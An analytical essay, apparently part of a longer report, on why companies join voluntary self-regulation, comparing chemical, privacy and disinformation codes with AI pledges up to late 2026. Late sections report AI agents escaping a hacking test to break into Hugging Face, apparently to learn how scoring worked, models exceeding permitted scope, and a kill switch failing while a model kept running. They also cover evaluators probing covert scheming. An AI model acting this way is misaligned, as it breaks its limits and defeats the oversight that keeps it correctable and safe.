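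The signatories promised, among other things, to make political advertisements more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers study disinformation. They reported on their own progress. The Commission assessed the code in 2020 and complained that companies applied it inconsistently and that their reports could not be used to compare platforms properly. The companies and other organisations wrote a more detailed version in 2022, with common measures for reporting.

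By then the European Union was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to elections. The code could therefore no longer prevent a law, but it could help a platform show that it was obeying one. In 2025 the code formally became a code of conduct under the act. Joining remained voluntary, but auditors now had to examine whether signatories kept their commitments.

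Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous year and would soon rename X, left the code in May 2023, before the act's obligations for the largest platforms took effect that August. The law had already passed, so a company that had signed only to forestall it would have had little reason to stay. But Google and Meta were in the same position and stayed, so the timing alone can't explain Twitter's decision. Musk had cut the company's staff and objected to much of what he called censorship, so the code was probably harder for him to accept than for other owners, on principle if not because of the expense. He may also have cared less about what European officials and advertisers thought of him.

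Twitter escaped the code's commitments by leaving, but was still subject to the act. Later in 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into X, partly into its measures against the manipulation of information. Companies that left earlier voluntary programmes, such as utilities in Climate Challenge or advertisers in the Network Advertising Initiative, had no law on the same subject to comply with.

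### Threat, trust and the comparison with AI

Regulatory threat usually explains the timing of voluntary programmes better than reputation does. Climate Challenge, the privacy programmes and the disinformation code all began while officials were openly considering or threatening a rule. Responsible Care is the main exception. Its founders had a damaged reputation to repair, and they started nearly five years after Bhopal, which would be slow if they were trying to stop a particular bill. The programme also lasted much longer than many of the privacy programmes. Distrust of chemicals persisted regardless of votes in Congress, and the industry association had a continuing reason to maintain the programme because any accident could embarrass it.

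However, neither motive was enough to make companies behave better. The utilities that signed late and the websites that bought TRUSTe's seal could get most of the benefit just by being listed. The chemical companies reassured investors without reducing their pollution any faster than their competitors. These cases show that a company can sincerely want the public's trust and still do very little to deserve it, if the public can't tell which companies deserve it. Researchers tend to study the famous and controversial programmes, though, so these cases don't show that such programmes are always useless.

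The nuclear industry came closest to solving this problem. King and Lenox note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations appears to have reduced the risk of accidents considerably. It had fewer companies to supervise than the chemical association did, and government regulation limited how fiercely they competed. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which one scholar called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

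The most advanced AI developers are also few in number, so they should find it easier to notice a member that isn't doing its share. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities, which mostly had local monopolies and could not lose customers to a more reckless rival. Members of a small group can also agree to keep the rules weak. Having few members therefore helps only if an outsider can punish a breach.

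AI also changes faster than any of these industries did. The chemical association took almost five years to write its codes and another fifteen to require outside certification, and its members were still running many of the same kinds of plant by then. An AI company may release several generations of models in two years, so a test that was demanding when the companies agreed on it could soon be trivial or miss a new danger. Companies can keep a promise to run such a test even as it protects people less and less.

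The hardest difference to overcome is how little outsiders can see of what AI companies do. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care's members were lagging only because a law made every sizeable plant, member or not, report its releases of the same chemicals every year. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI companies choose many of their own safety tests and can change them between models, and there is no agreed measure comparable to pounds of a chemical released. If an AI pledge failed as Responsible Care did, researchers might not be able to tell.

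## AI initiatives from 2016 to mid-2026 against regulation and opinion

Outsiders can see when AI companies join voluntary initiatives, but little of what the companies do about safety. The table below lists the main joint initiatives alongside the official actions and changes in public opinion closest to them in time.

| Initiative | Founders' stated reason | Official action before | Official action after | Sharp change in opinion |
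|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 28 September 2016 | To study best practice and improve public understanding of AI | White House workshops on AI, May to July 2016 | White House report on AI, 12 October 2016 | None |
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023, and Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | To make advanced AI safe, secure and trustworthy | News of a federal investigation of OpenAI, 13 July | Senators' framework for an AI law, September; Biden's executive order, 30 October | Worry had risen sharply since December 2022 |
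| AI Alliance, 5 December 2023 | To support open innovation and open science in AI | Biden's executive order, 30 October | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, 8 December | None; worry stayed high |
| Munich elections accord, 16 February 2024 | To stop deceptive AI content from misleading voters | US regulator rules against AI voices in robocalls, 8 February | European Parliament passes the AI Act, 13 March | None |
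| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | To manage severe risks from the most capable models | EU governments give the AI Act final approval, the same day | AI Act enters into force, 1 August | None |
| EU code of practice, 10 July 2025 | To make it simpler to comply with the AI Act (the European Commission's reason) | Commission refuses to delay the Act, 4 July | The Act's duties on model providers begin, 2 August | None |
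| Call by three laboratory heads, 17 June 2026 | AI is too important to leave to technology companies alone | US restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, days earlier | Commission's power to fine model providers due to begin, 2 August | Mixed; some polls had worsened that spring |

### How much the dates can show

Every row has an official action within two weeks of the initiative. How strongly this supports the regulatory explanation depends on how many kinds of official action the compiler counts, because officials act on AI very often. Suppose officials in Washington, Brussels and the large US states together take one notable action a month on average, at random times. A randomly chosen date then has about a 60% chance of falling within two weeks of such an action, and seven dates would all do so only about 3% of the time. If officials act once a week, the chance is 98% for one date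 and 88% for all seven, so the match would be almost no evidence for the regulatory explanation.

It is easy to link too many regulatory events to an initiative. Colorado's governor signed an AI law four days before companies made the Seoul commitments, and the California Senate passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on the same day as the commitments. Someone who believed that American states were driving the companies could put either event in the table instead of the European one. Pollsters ask the same question about AI only once or twice a year, so the opinion column would have fewer entries even if executives cared as much about opinion as about regulation.

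Governments also set many of the dates. Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and announced the elections accord at the annual Munich Security Conference. These dates reflect when politicians wanted an announcement rather than when companies decided to take part.

The companies had more control over when to found the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft started the Partnership when no major legislature was close to passing an AI law, and they said it did not intend to lobby governments, so a wish to forestall regulation explains it poorly. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favours open development, five weeks after Biden's order told officials to study the risks of models that anyone can download. EU negotiators were then deciding what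 rules should apply to such models. An attempt to shape regulation explains the Alliance well, although its members also had a commercial interest in weakening the leading closed developers.

Dates can rule out some explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect. Choosing among the rest requires looking at what the people involved wanted from each other.

### What officials and companies expected in 2023

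In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and warned them that they were responsible for the safety of their products. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) describes the July commitments as the result of months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. Much of the pressure seems to have come from the administration, which Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) credits with writing the text.

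Officials did not offer the companies the pledge as a substitute for legislation. Biden said at the announcement that the technologies would "require some new laws, regulations and oversight". His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, made the same point in an interview in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The day before the announcement, an official told reporters that forthcoming executive action would involve "more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023). Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the pledge, told Sanger three years later that officials had known voluntary promises would not be enough. His account may be self-serving, but it is consistent with the administration's statements in 2023.

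In the text that OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies say they intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the companies that joined in September, has the same clause. Because this wording makes the pledge temporary, it would suit a company that expected a law and wanted to shape it from the start better than one that hoped to prevent any law.

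Several executives described the pledge this way. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to their discussion. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they would "create a model for other governments to follow". On 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared before a Senate subcommittee to discuss a framework for AI legislation by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Smith (2023) used the pledge to support this particular kind of law, calling the framework a strong and positive step and praising it for building on the July commitments.

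*7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, described the companies' standards as both "an effort to forestall, or shape, legislative and regulatory moves" and a way to signal that the companies were dealing with AI thoughtfully. The report predicted that the agreement would probably not slow legislation. It also described pressure from Europe, where regulators were close to adopting their own law, which had prompted many of the companies to encourage American rules.

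Much of the pledge described existing practice, which is what a company would try to write down if it wanted to shape a law. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. The companies also promised to guard their models' unreleased weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, but these were already among their most valuable trade secrets. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any model then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies therefore took on very few new duties for existing products when they signed.

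The companies promised to give significant attention to whether a model could copy itself, a danger that few voters or legislators were asking about. This promise probably reflects real worry among AI researchers, including some at the companies. The text also says that red-teaming is essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI", so trust was a concern from the start.

Congress was so far from agreement that it is unclear why the companies felt any need to shape federal law. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House may have felt stymied by a split Congress and wanted to look as if it was doing something. This matches Lyon's theory that voluntary programmes are the weak tools of governments that can't legislate. If Bender was right, the companies had little to fear from Congress, but the president could still issue an executive order without it. Biden's order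 in October required developers of the most powerful new models to report their safety tests to the government, which made part of the July promise a duty until Trump revoked the order.

Bender also wondered why Nvidia and IBM had not signed, and suggested that the two companies were less interested in talk of machines becoming sentient. Both joined within two months. Apple did not join until July 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), a month after it had presented its own AI features. By then the pledge could hardly affect whether Biden issued an order, so Apple is likelier than the original seven to have signed in order to be seen as a responsible company.

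### Why the Frontier Model Forum followed five days later

The July pledge also largely explains the origin of the Frontier Model Forum. The companies had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, and four of the seven announced the Forum the following week. They may have been planning it for some time, but it also fulfilled their promise to the White House.

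The promise left open who would run such a forum. The four companies could set its entry rules and research agenda before any government body did by founding their own. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that companies know how their algorithms work and what data went into them, while regulators "will always be behind". He thought legislators would treat the Forum cautiously but also make use of it. A body that supplies officials with tests and definitions can influence a law without opposing it. The founders and their critics would both accept this description, but they disagree about whether the tests would be any good.

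### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, how it would detect severe risks and how it would keep them below that level. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

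The leading developers had already written such documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. For these two, the main effect of the Seoul promise was to commit other companies to do the same. A company that feared the technology would want this, and so would one that wanted its rivals to take on the burdens it had already accepted.

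The Seoul commitments were also similar to SB 1047, a bill California legislators were considering that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan. The companies could therefore have seen the commitments as a substitute for the bill or as preparation for it. But they made the commitments to the British and South Korean governments, which could not stop a vote in California. The 16 companies also included some from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, to which Californian politics mattered much less.

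### What companies gained by signing the EU code

The EU code is an easier case because the AI Act had already been in force for nearly a year when the Commission published the code, so signing could not prevent the Act. The main benefit of signing was that it made compliance easier to prove. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and warned other providers to expect more requests for information. It also said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

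Signing the code could also reduce a fine. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. When setting the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the code. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, so even a small reduction could cover a lot of administrative costs.

A company would still refuse to sign if the code demanded much more than the law. Suppose, hypothetically, that proving compliance independently costs 10 and proving it through the code costs 4. Signing is worthwhile only if the code's additional demands cost less than 6. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it made this calculation for each chapter. It said that the copyright provisions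 were an overreach and that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that it went far beyond the Act. Meta had reasons to dislike particular terms. For example, the copyright chapter commits signatories to keeping pirate websites out of their training data, and authors in the United States were suing Meta over its use of pirated books. Yet Meta had signed the White House, Munich and Seoul pledges, none of which gave a regulator the power to fine it. Its record suggests that Meta accepts promises when they impose little burden and declines one that officials with enforcement powers would read closely.

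Not all the companies that signed were enthusiastic. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. In early July, the French developer Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and within days Mistral announced that it would sign the code. Mistral's decision is what one would expect of a company that would rather not have the law but wants the least burdensome way to comply with it.

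Smaller developers risked less by signing because they took on only two of the three chapters. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most powerful models. OpenAI has to comply with all three chapters and is also subject to California's AI law. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's governance framework documents the safeguards this law calls for. A large company that must write such a document for one government can reuse much of it for another.

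### When federal pressure eased

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The threat of regulation fell but public distrust did not, so this comes close to a test of how companies act when only one of the two pressures eases.

This is an imperfect test of whether regulation motivates companies, because only the federal threat eased. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI laws. In September California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later that year. The EU code took effect around the same time. A company that cared only about regulation still had reason to maintain the parts of its voluntary programme that resembled these laws.

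The companies did not abandon their pledges at once. Less than three weeks after Trump revoked the order, OpenAI published its progress report for the Paris summit and said it remained committed to the promises it had made at earlier summits. But reaffirming a promise is easy, so a better test is whether a company kept a promise that had become hard to keep.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies only to Anthropic, but it influenced the shared initiatives. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The original policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and safeguards for each. Its central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise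 to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic moved strong protection against theft of its models by foreign governments from its own obligations to the recommendations. It kept all its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

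Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.
- It faced "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company had hoped that when models approached dangerous capabilities, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but federal discussion of safety had gained little traction.
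- It might be impossible for one company to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic emphasized competition more in its public statements. It told Business Insider that the change to its safety policy reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

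Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, had expected some people to be upset. On the day of the release, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons but say that it failed to correct that impression. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

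The forestalling explanation could explain the change, since the threat of federal law faded and Anthropic then dropped a burdensome promise. What Anthropic kept also overlaps with the law. Williams and Freund point out that the information in its Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU code expect. The overlap is incomplete, because the EU code also commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic's own explanation is that it needed regulation to restrain its competitors and gave up the promise because none came. In the assurance game, even a company that really fears the technology stops being careful once it decides that its rivals won't be.

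The rest of the policy is also consistent with an assurance game. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict precautions and allow itself to relax them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker precautions and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. But a company that only pretended to fear the technology could write the same policy, because it could decide for itself whether its lead was clear.

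Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, released in October 2024, allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Biden's order was still in force then and Trump had not yet won the election, so the easing of federal pressure in 2025 can't have caused the change. Someone looking for a regulatory cause could cite the California governor's veto of SB 1047 about two weeks earlier, but it is easy to find an event in a timeline that fits a given explanation.

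A larger problem is that the promise was becoming more of a burden at the same time. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, and promising one was almost no burden. By 2026 Anthropic's models were close to some of the thresholds, and a pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers. In the joining condition, k went up while p went down, and either change could have been enough to make Anthropic drop the pledge. The case does weaken the trust explanation. Distrust of AI companies was as widespread as ever, yet Anthropic gave up the promise that had most distinguished it from its competitors. Concern for its reputation may explain why it published its reasons and added new reports, but that concern wasn't strong enough to make it keep the pledge.

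### The call at the G7 summit

Federal pressure returned in a different form in June 2026, when the Trump administration cited national security and forced Anthropic to shut off international access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Days later, on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a closed lunch with heads of state at the G7 summit in France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Anthropic's Amodei reportedly wanted its members to exclude China and to cooperate on access to the most advanced models, the chip trade, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

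An attempt to shape regulation fits the timing well, because a company that has just lost foreign customers to a sudden government order has an obvious reason to prefer agreed rules. But the proposal would also have kept Chinese rivals out of the body that wrote the standards, and it named dangers that Amodei had been warning about for years. The three men also may not have wanted the same thing. The account of an American-led coalition without China comes from unnamed sources. In the remarks that OpenAI released, Altman asked for "an international forum" that would set globally accepted testing standards and give nations a place to cooperate, and he did not mention American leadership or excluding China.

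## The White House accord and the planned standards body of autumn 2026

Less than a month after the G7 lunch, AI agents built by OpenAI left a test of hacking skill that they should have stayed inside and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, but why they did it is less certain.

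The other companies soon admitted failures of their own. OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had told it on 3 August about tests in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their permitted scope. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed failures to contain their models in September. That month Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics website in June. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

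### From a federal body to a private one

The largest developers had accepted some federal involvement before the breach. In early June Trump signed an order on voluntary government review of the most advanced models, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that "democratic institutions" should continue to develop safety frameworks to promote accountability and public trust.

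In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the strongest models before companies released them. He modeled it on FINRA and expected the industry to provide most of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so the essay can't have started the project.

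On 23 September Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. The next day, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies now planned to found the body themselves, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account of The Information's story, 李 (2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

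This account of the draft order comes from unnamed people, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified it. OpenAI has confirmed on the record that the companies were working on a standards body, but it has not confirmed why the federal version failed.

### How the planned body compares with FINRA

The original reporting describes the standards authority as a plan, although one news aggregator has described it as already launched. The companies hoped to start it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September their working group was still discussing possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had not approached some of the people on its list.

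The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A centre within the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

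The companies borrowed the idea from FINRA, but FINRA depends on powers that Congress gave it under the Securities Exchange Act.

| | FINRA | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute, with oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission | None; companies would found it themselves |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities for the public | Not settled |
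| Rules | Most need the commission's approval | No government approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with a right of appeal to the commission | Not announced |

FINRA's penalties work because membership is compulsory. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer trade for the public, so it will pay a large fine to remain a member. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a private body and keep selling its models.

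Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 100 a year and would lose a tenth of its customers if it lost its membership. Membership is then worth 10, so if the authority fined the developer 15 for skipping a test, the developer would do better to resign than to pay. The authority can therefore punish its members only as much as customers value membership, unless a government requires companies to be members to do business. The nuclear institute set up after Three Mile Island was backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant.

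The authority would also decide which models count as "frontier" and so need evaluation. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers. However, the planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-weight developers. This exemption makes it less likely that the plan is meant to raise competitors' costs, but it would end once their models became capable enough, and customers might meanwhile start to prefer models that the authority had approved.

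According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticised companies and policymakers for sometimes responding to fears about risk by creating another organisation. All three companies had helped to found the Forum. This criticism will be hard to answer if the new authority gets no more power over its members than the Forum has.

### The accord's four layers

Five days after The Information's report, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The text runs to fewer than 400 words and lists four layers of control for each company:

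1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
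4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking reads like a description of the Hugging Face breach. The earlier hacking incidents probably prompted the meeting, rather than OpenAI's decision at the end of September to cancel the release of a new model, as Fladgate suggests. The cancellation became public only on 28 September, and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) links to an Axios story from 24 September that covered plans for the meeting.

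The accord creates no new legal requirements, and its text sets out what companies "should" do, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The ending, as reproduced by The Western Journal, is firmer, with the signatories writing that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The difference could matter in court because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, as it did when TRUSTe skipped checks it had promised. A broken commitment is easier to present as deception than a failure to do what a company "should" do.

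Otherwise nothing in the accord would punish a company that ignored it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by CNA, doubted that audits would prevent more incidents, but he thought companies couldn't simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing louder.

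Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft credited the administration with writing the text. If Zuckerberg is right, the accord is better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept, and they accepted outside audits but no penalties. But six companies had to agree, so the text may show only what the most reluctant of them would sign.

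The accord also leaves the audits largely undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. One company could give experts months of access to its training systems while another hired a consultant who had helped to design its controls, and both could claim to have complied.

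Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have held a meeting of its board committee. These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But a company could meet them by signing one contract and holding one meeting, and none of them is a deadline for completing an audit or publishing its results.

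### Pressure from courts, states and Congress

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The companies also faced a growing number of lawsuits, and some plaintiffs sought much more than money.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight more states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Those states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's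 AI division*.

On 12 November four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint relies partly on warnings by the companies' executives. Boston 25 News cites Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". An executive who admits a danger to justify precautions can therefore help an opponent who wants much stricter ones. The plaintiffs also write that no industry has a right to regulate itself when its products are so dangerous.

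California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same week it announced new agreements with outside evaluators. He called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Congress was also considering bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam in *United States*. None had passed, but in November the Democrats won back control of Congress and stressed the need to regulate AI. California's law on safety frameworks was already in force, New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate binding rules for frontier developers, with a new regulator and "significant penalties",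 according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

The order of these events limits what they can explain.

| Pressure | Date | Before the accord of 29 September? | Before the evaluator agreements of 16 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety law takes effect | January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Florida sues OpenAI | June | Yes | Yes |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Under way, but unconfirmed | Yes |
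| Eight states sue OpenAI | October | No | Yes |
| Democrats win Congress | November | No | Yes |
| Australia announces binding rules | 10 November | No | Yes |
| Non-profits sue five developers | 12 November | No | Yes |
| California sues OpenAI | Mid-November | No | Same week |

Companies can act on what they expect, so a November election could still have influenced a September pledge. But most of the pressure on this list came after the accord. Most of it also came before the evaluator agreements, although OpenAI must have begun negotiating with the four organisations some time before it announced the agreements.

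### OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

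OpenAI gave several reasons. It said that "public reporting from independent assessments can give people a clearer view" of how companies manage the growing risks of AI. It also expected the evaluators to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It added that the work would "also support our commitments under the White House Accord". These reasons correspond to public trust, fear of the technology and a promise to the government.

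ITPro reads too much into the remark about the accord by treating it as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. Work that "also" supports a commitment may have another purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes too far the other way when he writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. No law required the agreements, but Florida had asked a judge to require outside oversight, and OpenAI could now say that it had some.

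A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had given similar reasons, saying that outside assessments helped to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and "foster trust". It was published before the breach, the accord and most of the lawsuits, so OpenAI didn't invent these reasons in response to them. But since the reasons hardly changed, they can't explain why OpenAI gave evaluators deeper access in 2026. The breach is a more plausible explanation, because it showed that OpenAI's existing checks had missed something serious.

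The new access is still narrower than Altman promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Under the November agreements, OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

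Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic. Mowshowitz, however, was pleased with the agreements and considered the evaluators credible, but he also concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator and doesn't specify a level of access. A joint promise can thus hold a company to a lower standard than one it had already set for itself.

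Some of the restrictions are reasonable, because a developer has to protect its models from theft and an evaluator could leak secrets by accident. OpenAI also published protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. How much the restrictions matter will depend on whether OpenAI uses them to keep evaluators away from embarrassing evidence. Outsiders could learn that this had happened only if the evaluators were free to tell them.

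### Why companies continued after federal oversight stalled

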